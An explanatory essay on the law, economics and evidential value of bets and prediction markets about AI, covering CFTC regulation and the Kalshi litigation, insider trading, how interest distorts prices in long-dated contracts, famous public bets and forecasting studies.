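American law treats public markets differently from private wagers. Prediction markets list *event contracts*, which typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. The Commodity Exchange Act covers *swaps*, which include contracts whose payment depends on an event with a potential economic consequence. An exchange offering them to the general public must register with the CFTC, which argues that federal law then overrides state gambling laws.

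Read literally, the definition of a swap could also cover private bets, since a bet on US GDP, for example, depends on an event with obvious economic consequences. The Act generally bars individuals with less than $10 million invested from entering into swaps outside a registered exchange. The CFTC has shown no sign of pursuing economists for such bets, and has been more concerned with how the definition applies to sportsbooks and exchanges. In *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, Tupikova (2026) reports that the agency excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition in October 2026 and proposed to include event contracts explicitly.

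Congress also gave the CFTC power to bar contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest. The power covers contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, acts that are illegal under federal or state law, or similar activities that the agency identifies. In 2011 the CFTC banned all contracts in the five named categories. The law firm Cahill points out that the agency neither defined the categories nor required the public-interest finding that the statute calls for, and that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has caused a dispute.

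The CFTC's most important dispute was with the exchange Kalshi. In 2023 the agency barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress, reasoning that betting on elections is a form of gaming and is illegal in many states. Kalshi sued, and a federal district court in Washington ruled for it in September 2024. The court held that gaming means playing games, and that elections are not games. It rejected the CFTC's definition of gaming as betting on anything, because every event contract would then involve gaming, although Congress had singled out only a few kinds for review. The CFTC appealed but dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of administration, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

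By the same reasoning, most AI questions are clearly open to trading. Unemployment, GDP and the release of a new model are not games. The exceptions are questions about actual games. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to define gaming as a rule-governed activity that people do for recreation or entertainment, with results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Contracts on David Levy's chess match against a computer or AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol would involve gaming. A contract on whether an AI would win a Nobel Prize would not, because the agency regards prizes that depend on judges' opinions of merit as contests rather than games.

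### Growth, and a fight with the states

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, but much of it had nothing to do with forecasting the economy or technology. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) cites agency figures showing that 1.55 million customer accounts traded about $6 billion in sports contracts in December 2025. The 2011 rule appears to ban these contracts, because sports are gaming under the CFTC's own proposed definition, but the agency has defended the exchanges that list them.

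States see the same contracts as unlicensed sports betting. In September 2026, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the states or the CFTC should regulate Kalshi's sports bets (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia then urged the court to take the case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). By November, three federal appeals courts had disagreed on the question, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck (*262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). In late October, one day after the CFTC sued Utah to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

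A win for the states wouldn't necessarily end trading on AI. If the Supreme Court held that football results lack the economic consequences that make a contract a swap, a contract on unemployment could still easily qualify. A contract on which chatbot leads a popularity ranking would be harder to defend. For now, an exchange that lists such a contract has to deal with both federal regulators and hostile state prosecutors.

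The federal rules are also changing. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule to replace the flat ban of 2011. The agency will first ask whether a contract involves one of the listed activities and then whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so the 2011 version was still in force in early December. On December 3, the agency had also proposed limits on how exchanges can attract customers, including restrictions on "risk-free" bonuses, undisclosed payments to influencers and funding accounts by credit card.

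### Contracts on mass death

An American exchange that wanted to list a contract on an AI catastrophe would face the restrictions on contracts involving war or terrorism. Under the final rule, a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines who gets paid. The June proposal explained that this can include a neutrally worded contract if an act of war or terrorism could satisfy its terms. For example, a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants will keep functioning would involve war, because a bombing is one way they could stop.

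A contract that pays if the world's population falls by 10% within five years doesn't mention war, but a nuclear war could make it pay, so on this reasoning it involves war. The proposal lets an exchange avoid this by listing the causes that count. That works for a contract on a president leaving office, which can count resignation or losing an election and exclude murder. It works less well for an AI catastrophe, because many of the feared causes fall into the forbidden categories. An AI might start a war between countries or help a terrorist make a virus, and the exchange would have to exclude both.

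Under the proposal, terrorism also includes a politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day. Tyler Cowen thought that warning signs such as a cyberattack would alert investors to the danger from AI.

An exchange might have more success with a contract on a published statistic. The CFTC wrote that a contract on oil closing above $120 a barrel doesn't involve war, even though wars move oil prices, because a published price decides who wins. It was also less concerned about contracts on crime rates over a wide area than about contracts on particular crimes, since the broader contracts are useful for insurance and give nobody a reason to commit a specific act. A contract on an official death rate has some of the same advantages. But if it paid only after millions of deaths, many people would still see it as much more like a contract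 on the bombing of a uranium plant.

The new approach doesn't automatically ban contracts that involve war. Under the June proposal, the CFTC would have to begin a review within ten days of the listing and decide within 90. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading but couldn't require it. If it issued no order by the deadline, trading could continue. The law therefore makes it difficult and risky, but not impossible, to list a mass-death contract.

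For full human extinction, the legal question hardly matters, since nobody would be left to collect on the contract.

### Which AI questions have markets

The table gives examples of AI questions on the main sites.

| Question | Site | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company has the top-ranked AI model? | Polymarket, Kalshi | Real | Often the end of the month |
| Will "AI" be *Time*'s Person of the Year? | Polymarket, Kalshi | Real | December 2025 |
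| Will OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI? | Polymarket | Real | End of 2026 |
| What will US unemployment or inflation be? | Kalshi | Real | Often the next official release |
| Will all 17 of deBoer's conditions hold? | Manifold | Play | February 2029 |
| Will AI wipe out humanity? | Manifold | Play | 2030 and later |
| When will someone announce the first general AI? | Metaculus | None | Forecasters choose a date |
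| Will the world's population fall by 10% within five years? | Metaculus | None | 2100 |

The real-money questions are mostly about the next few weeks or months, and they tend to concern events that are easy to observe and not very important. Traders bet $74 million at Polymarket and Kalshi on *Time*'s 2025 Person of the Year, about 185 times as much as both sides staked in all twelve agreed AI bets. The questions most relevant to the argument about AI risk, on extinction and economic upheaval, have attracted mostly play money or no money at all.

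The contract on OpenAI and AGI depends on an announcement, so it isn't the exception it appears to be. OpenAI could build an AGI and call it something else, or it could apply the name to a system that Gary Marcus would not accept as AGI. A trader has to forecast what the company will announce as well as what it will build.

### People who know too much to bet

Employees of AI companies often know the answers to such questions before anyone else. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a company releases its new model by the end of June trades at 50 cents. An engineer who has seen the model fail its tests puts the chance at 10%. The engineer could buy the opposite contract, also at 50 cents, and expect to gain 40 cents on each one. Enough of this trading would push the price of the first contract toward 10 cents and give the public a much better forecast. But the engineer's gain would come from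 people who had bought the first contract at 50 cents in good faith.

CFTC Rule 180.1 makes it illegal for an engineer to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to their employer. The rule doesn't ban all trading by people who know more than others. A wheat farmer can generally trade on what they know about their own crop, because doing so betrays nobody's confidence. Most employees of AI companies, however, have promised to keep their employer's secrets.

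In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory about prediction markets, after an exchange closed two cases against its own members over alleged insider trading. The same month, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. From January 29, 2027, American exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), which should make anonymous trading on them harder.

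These rules protect ordinary traders, who would otherwise lose to insiders and might stop trading, but they also keep the best information out of the price. The CFTC recognized this conflict in its June proposal. When reviewing a contract on war or another listed activity, it would consider whether the only people with real insight are legally unable to trade. If they are, the price may reflect little more than outsiders' guesses about each other's guesses.

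A contract on a model release is not quite that bad, because outsiders can study a company's hiring, computing power and past release schedule. But the price is unlikely to reflect what the company's engineers know.

The restriction also means that refusing a bet isn't necessarily a sign of doubt. A researcher at an AI company could lose their job for betting on that company's next model. Even a bet on AGI by 2030 could be a problem if the researcher's confidence comes from unpublished results. Miles Brundage had left OpenAI by the time he bet against Marcus. A current employee has more freedom to bet on something remote from their work, such as global GDP in 2040, but they may know no more about it than anyone else.

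### How many bets the law prevents

The law does not appear to be a major reason why AI bets are scarce. If it were, some people should have negotiated terms and then backed out because of legal advice, but no such case stands out in the public record. Musk never answered his challengers, Alexander wanted a later deadline, and Scott Sumner refused to bet for practical and personal reasons.

Colbourn came closest to a legal obstacle, because he had heard that he probably couldn't make an enforceable pledge of his house. He and Grilo made the bet anyway, though this legal problem made it riskier for Grilo.

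People who drop a bet after consulting a lawyer usually don't announce it, so there may be cases that nobody knows about. But bettors who did reach agreement published their names, stakes and deadlines, which suggests they had little fear of prosecution. People sometimes do this even for very large sums, as Balaji Srinivasan did with his $1 million bet on bitcoin.

Enforceability also matters less when two people disagree sharply. Suppose the right to sue raised the chance that an opponent would pay from 70% to 95%. Someone staking $1 to win $4 would then need a 21% chance of winning to break even, down from 26%. That would change the decision of someone who put their chance at 23%, but not of someone who put it at 50%, and the loudest arguments about AI are between people who are at least that far apart. For a $500 bet, the right to sue may not be worth much anyway, since the legal fees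 and trouble could easily exceed the winnings.

Unenforceability probably does discourage large bets between strangers, but it can't explain why people who know and trust each other rarely bet on AI.

### Why distant markets give poor prices

On a registered exchange, traders have less reason to worry about being paid, because everyone puts up the money in advance. As with escrow, though, the money is tied up until the contract settles, and earns nothing unless the exchange pays interest.

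Suppose a trader can safely earn 5% a year elsewhere. After *T* years, each dollar would have grown to *g* = 1.05^*T*. If the trader is sure that an event has a chance *p*, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth buying only at a price below

*p*/*g*

The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, is worth buying only below (1 − *p*)/*g*. Because the two prices add up to $1, this means the first contract must cost more than

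1 − (1 − *p*)/*g*

Even someone who knows the true chance has no reason to trade at a price between these two and hold the contract to the end. The table shows how wide the gap gets.

| Years until payment | Prices that an informed trader would leave alone if the true chance is 2% | If the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 7 cents | 48 to 52 cents |
| 3 | 2 to 15 cents | 43 to 57 cents |
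| 5 | 2 to 23 cents | 39 to 61 cents |
| 10 | 1 to 40 cents | 31 to 69 cents |

The effect is worst for unlikely events. If a few enthusiasts pushed a ten-year contract on an AI disaster to 30 cents, a skeptic who knew the true chance was 2% could buy the opposite side for 70 cents. The skeptic would almost certainly get $1 back, but 70 cents invested at 5% a year would grow to about $1.14 in the same time, so the skeptic would do better not to bet. The price would then stay too high, and a newspaper that reported a 30% chance of disaster would overstate the risk by a factor of 15.

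Traders don't have to hold a contract to the end. If the skeptic expected the enthusiasts to lose interest within a year, buying "no" at 70 cents and selling at 85 would be an excellent trade. But the skeptic would have to predict other traders' moods, and the enthusiasts might push the price of "yes" up to 45 cents first.

Interest on open positions narrows the gap, and Kalshi began paying it in 2024. If an exchange paid 4% a year on the money staked, the top of the ten-year range for a 2% event would fall from 40 cents to about 15, which is still more than seven times the true chance. Traders also have to trust the exchange to survive for ten years and judge the result fairly.

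Exchanges have their own reason to prefer short contracts. They earn fees when people trade, and a customer can put the same $100 into a new football game every week. If that customer instead buys a contract on AI that settles in 2036 and holds it, the exchange may earn one fee in a decade.

A private bet between people who trust each other can have an advantage over a regulated market, because they can keep their stakes invested until the bet is over. Moll can do this because he is betting on honor. Someone who took his side of the growth bet at the same odds on an exchange that paid no interest would pay 80 cents for a contract that returned $1 in early 2034 if fast growth never came. Even if they were 95% sure of winning, they could expect to earn only about 2.3% a year.

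## What a settled bet proves

Suppose bettors overcame all these obstacles and settled hundreds of bets on AI. How much anyone else could learn from the results would depend on how far apart the bettors' forecasts had been. If one person gave an event a chance *p*, another gave it a smaller chance *q*, and it happens, an observer should multiply the odds that the first person is the better guide by

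*p*/*q*

If it doesn't happen, the observer should multiply the odds in favor of the second person by

(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)

Statisticians call these numbers *likelihood ratios*. In the Olympiad bet, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Paul Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio was 2:1 for Yudkowsky if AI won gold and 1.1:1 for Christiano if it didn't. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky 10% likely to be the better guide should have raised that to 18% after AI won gold, or lowered it to 9% if it hadn't.

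The table compares this with other pairs of forecasts. The growth forecasts are invented but fit the terms of the August 2026 bet.

| Event | Forecasts | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold | 16% and 8% | 2:1 for the higher forecast | 1.1:1 for the lower |
| Explosive growth by the end of 2033 | 40% and 5% | 8:1 | 1.6:1 |
| Mild disagreement about any event | 60% and 40% | 1.5:1 | 1.5:1 |
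| Sharp disagreement about any event | 90% and 10% | 9:1 | 9:1 |
| Human extinction by a deadline | 50% and almost 0% | Nobody is left to judge | 2:1 |

The extinction forecasts are roughly those of Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo. If humanity survives 2027, the odds favoring Grilo's forecast over Colbourn's will only about double.

More bets would help, but slowly. If Yudkowsky's figures were right every time, each bet like the one on the Olympiad would double the odds in his favor 16% of the time and cut them by about 9% the rest of the time. The typical gain would be 3.5% per bet, so he would need about 67 bets to reach 10:1. The bets would also have to be independent, and the open AI bets aren't, because a sudden halt in AI progress would decide most of them at once.

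Even 2:1 may be too large a shift for the Olympiad bet. One reader of Christiano's announcement wanted to move by only 1.05:1. Another explained that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, while people really wanted to compare the two men's theories of AI. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

He expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky. He wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, but he could have made both from news of the medal, without a bet. A reader in the same discussion, who didn't bet, had put the chance of a gold medal at 30%, so the result favored that reader over Yudkowsky by almost 2:1.

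Luck played a part too. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team whose difficulty ratings Epoch AI used, rated the five problems that the AI models solved at 25 or lower and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. With a second hard problem, the models might have missed a gold medal, although the officials would probably have lowered the threshold for gold. Before the contest, Epoch AI had warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google's specialized mathematics system, might reveal nothing new.

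### Caplan's winning streak

Bryan Caplan considers one win weak evidence of good judgment but a long streak strong evidence. He had won all 20 of his settled public bets by January 2020. Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 in a row by early 2023.

Even stakes don't mean an even chance of winning, so Caplan's betting record may be less extraordinary than an admirer on Econlib thought. The admirer considered the bets close enough to even odds, on average, to compare the record to calling 20 coin tosses in a row, a feat with odds of more than a million to one against it. If Caplan had a 90% chance of winning each bet, he would win 24 in a row 8% of the time. If he had a 97% chance, he would do so almost half the time.

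Many of his bets seem to have been that safe. Caplan's (2016) inventory starts with a bet of $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. Another bet was $20 at even money that France, Germany and Italy would still use the euro at the end of 2010. A reader of *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets* was amazed that someone had bet him at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination when 14 candidates were still in the race.

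The post credits Caplan with knowing "what pitches to swing at". That is a real skill, but the streak may owe as much to his opponents. Several readers suspected that people accept bad terms because they don't mind losing $20 or $100 to make a point. Another reader noted that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down. At even money, he should expect to profit from any bet he is more than 50% likely to win. If he had taken 24 bets with an 80% chance each, he would have lost about five, so a perfect record suggests that he passes up many good bets.

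He has also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 30 days after the deadline. One of Caplan's readers argued that he would have lost only on a technicality, because the real dispute was whether the EU would collapse. Another replied that a single departure was a bad test of that, and that choosing it showed that both sides were overconfident. The same readers expect his winning streak to end with a bet against global warming that will be settled in the late 2020s.

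In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan attributes his success to starting from long-run averages, ignoring the latest news, and looking for people who exaggerate. Before betting Tyler Cowen on unemployment, he looked at all the figures since 1948 and assumed the future would resemble the past. He advises others to "target thinkers who say, 'This time it's different.'"

This method works very well for ordinary economic questions, but people who fear AI claim that this time *is* different. During a quiet period, a forecaster who always bets that things will stay normal and one who can tell when they won't would both win every bet. The likelihood ratio is 1:1, so 24 wins in quiet conditions can't show which kind of forecaster Caplan is. A commenter on Econlib made the related point that 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects.

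Caplan's record does support a general suspicion of dramatic claims. When he made his bet with Matthew Barnett on university exams, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. If he is right, a person who bets against every such promise will win at least 95% of the time but lose on the few technologies that matter most.

The exam bet is his best-known test on AI so far, and it has gone badly for him. ChatGPT had earned a D on his midterm. He expected a C within a year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote on Bet On It, and he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%.

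Caplan's win over Cowen was stronger evidence than most, because Cowen had been so confident. Readers recalled that Cowen had given 10:1 odds, which makes sense only for someone who put the chance of unemployment falling below 5% at less than 9%. If Caplan had put it at 80%, the result was about nine times as likely under his forecast as under Cowen's. Even so, Cowen kept much of his theory. Econlib reported that he pointed to weak wages as a sign that the labor market had not returned to normal. The bet settled whether unemployment would fall below 5%, but the two economists still disagreed about what the fall meant.

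### Bets made for other reasons

A result is also weaker evidence of a bettor's beliefs if the bettor wasn't trying to make money. For example, in the bet announced in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organization Manheim chooses if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one Grilo chooses.

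Manheim breaks even at a 33% chance of such high unemployment. If he put the chance at 36%, for example, he would expect to gain only $80. He called the bet "pretty close to fair" by his own estimate and said he had made it mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on record. He also described it as a hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he was right.

Only part of his pessimism was about AI. He also expected trouble from US economic policy under Donald Trump and saw a growing chance of recession. He could win the bet whether the AI companies did well or badly, because he thought they would probably displace workers if they did well and the market might crash if they did badly.

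A reader, Dan Keys, objected that people who see betting as a virtue accept bets on which they expect to gain almost nothing. He thought onlookers learn more when both sides believe they have a large advantage. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, thought Manheim should have received at least 3:1, because Grilo was willing to offer 2:1 on the same question for 2029. Odds halfway between the two men's estimates would have been more informative to onlookers. At 2:1, onlookers learn that Manheim's estimate is probably above 33% and Grilo's is below it, but they can't tell whether Grilo's is 30% or 1%.

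Colbourn bet partly to raise money for a cause. Such motives distort prices less in a large market, where other traders can profit from correcting the errors. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied anonymous records of trades on Kalshi before the 2024 US presidential election. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. Crane and Strumpf think this behavior most resembles political expression. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

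A private bet on AI has no such traders to correct it. Most people in the known AI bets have made only one or two, so they are more like Kalshi's one-time traders than like the people who set its prices.

### Whether money improves forecasts

Economists have often assumed that people forecast better with their own money at stake. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues tested this in *Prediction Markets* (2004), using 208 American football games. They compared TradeSports, where people bet real money, with NewsFutures, where people traded with play money and could win a few prizes worth several hundred dollars. For each game, they recorded the last price before noon on game day.

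The two markets were almost equally accurate. TradeSports gave its favorites an average chance of 65.1%, and 65.9% of them won. The figures for NewsFutures were 65.6% and 66.8%. On average, TradeSports gave the losing team a 43.9% chance and NewsFutures gave it 43.6%, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money canceled out. It gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives the rich more influence over prices, whether or not they forecast well. On NewsFutures, people could become rich only by forecasting well, and some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

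Football is an easy case for play money, because fans already have plenty of statistics and expert opinion. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of play-money markets on people's personal goals, earlier research found that real money improved accuracy for events other than sports. AI questions are probably more like those events, because finding out how a benchmark works takes effort, which money might encourage.

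The size of the stakes may also matter. Crane and Strumpf scored forecasts of the 2024 presidential race by their squared error, so lower scores are better. Markets without limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which let each trader stake at most $850 per contract, scored 0.219. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang that used another measure of accuracy and ranked PredictIt above Kalshi and Polymarket.

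The national race was also a single event. If a market gave Trump a 60% chance and a model gave him 50%, his victory favored the market over the model by only 1.2:1. The state and Senate races add some evidence, but many of their results were probably correlated.

Other experiments have compared trading with asking people what they think. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper, reports on more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 geopolitical events. The researchers randomly assigned them to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, and receive scores for accuracy. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for typical errors. The teams' advantage was largest at the start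 of questions that took a long time to settle. That is encouraging for forecasting AI risk, where the important questions take years to settle and money tied up in a market earns little.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared market prices and stated beliefs even more closely, because the same people supplied both. They asked 535 volunteers to state a probability before each trade, on 113 questions such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal. The volunteers received a $250 gift card for taking part, whatever their results. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.5, market prices scored 0.227 and a simple average of stated beliefs scored 0.283. With weighting and corrections like those in the 2017 study, the stated beliefs scored 0.210, slightly better than the prices, though the difference could have been luck.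 Combining beliefs with prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

So the traders' prices left out some of what they knew. In 16% of orders, people offered to trade at a price that would lose them money, judging by their own stated belief. Some were probably closing an earlier trade to secure a profit, which is sensible, but such an order doesn't reveal what they believed. Because nobody's pay depended on accuracy, the experiment doesn't show whether real stakes would have helped.

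Markets can also be of little practical benefit over simpler methods. *Prediction Without Markets* compared markets with polls and statistical models on several thousand sports and film events. According to Dana and colleagues, betting markets predicted football only very slightly better than polls, and models with two or three variables did almost as well as the markets.

### Scoring forecasts without a bet

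A contest can penalize forecasters for exaggerating even if no money is involved. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues entered their two markets in a football contest that awarded 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability a forecaster gave to the losing team. Someone who is 70% sure that a team will win and says so expects to earn 16 points. If they say 90% instead, they earn 96 points when right and lose 224 when wrong, so they expect to earn nothing. The contest discourages exaggeration, as Alex Tabarrok wants bets to do, but nobody has to find an opponent or collect a debt.

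At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey that shows what people can learn this way. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 forecasters came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Almost three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

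The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
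| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two benchmarks and fairly well on two others, but their forecasts for cybersecurity and revenue were much too low. OpenAI also raised its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons, a change the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

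If a believer and a skeptic had made one even-money bet on whether a result would beat the median forecast, the believer would have won if the question was about revenue, and the skeptic would have won if it was about software. A single bet also could not have shown how badly the forecasters judged their own uncertainty. Epoch AI reports that 111 people gave ranges for revenue that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure, but only 58% of the ranges did.

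The survey also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. Those with later dates predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately, but the difference could be luck. If hundreds of forecasters and five benchmarks can't separate the two views, a bet between two people on one benchmark is unlikely to. Some people would expect slow change even with high scores, because they think the scores matter less, so the benchmarks may not test their disagreement at all.

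Betting would have required people who disagreed with each other, whereas the survey mostly reached people who expected rapid progress. It might also have made forecasters more careful. Some predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score, probably because they hadn't checked the limit. Someone about to stake $1,000 might have looked it up, and an opponent would have.

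### Whether betting changes how people argue

Caplan answers many of these doubts by arguing that bets improve discussion even if the results prove little. After losing the unemployment bet, Cowen complained that betting locks people into positions and makes winners celebrate. Caplan replied that people *should* have to state their positions clearly. He thought the celebrations did less harm than "the eternal celebratory mindset of pundits who refuse to specify in advance" what would count as winning.

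A reader of the statistics post describes offering to stake $10 against the other person's $100 whenever someone calls an event certain. People then tend to back down, and a "sure thing" often turns out to mean about a 70% chance. The offer improves their estimate before the event happens, whether or not they bet. But this is only one person's recollection.

It is also unclear whether results persuade the audience. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that Michael Vassar asked his opponent in the bet how to turn a win into "people actually updating". If people forget the question by the time the bet settles, most of the benefit has to come from the earlier argument over terms.

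Researchers could test this by recruiting writers who publish predictions about AI and randomly dividing them into three groups. They could offer the first group a cash bet on each prediction, ask the second to give probabilities and publish their scores, and leave the third alone. Raters who didn't know each writer's group would then count how many later predictions included a date and a measurable result, and check how accurate they were.

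If bets raised the share of writers who made such predictions from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need about 95 writers for each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Far fewer people have made all the best-known AI bets combined. If the writers who received only scores improved just as much, the money would have been unnecessary. The researchers should also count each writer's published predictions, because writers could avoid losing bets by keeping their more interesting ideas to themselves, as Cowen feared.
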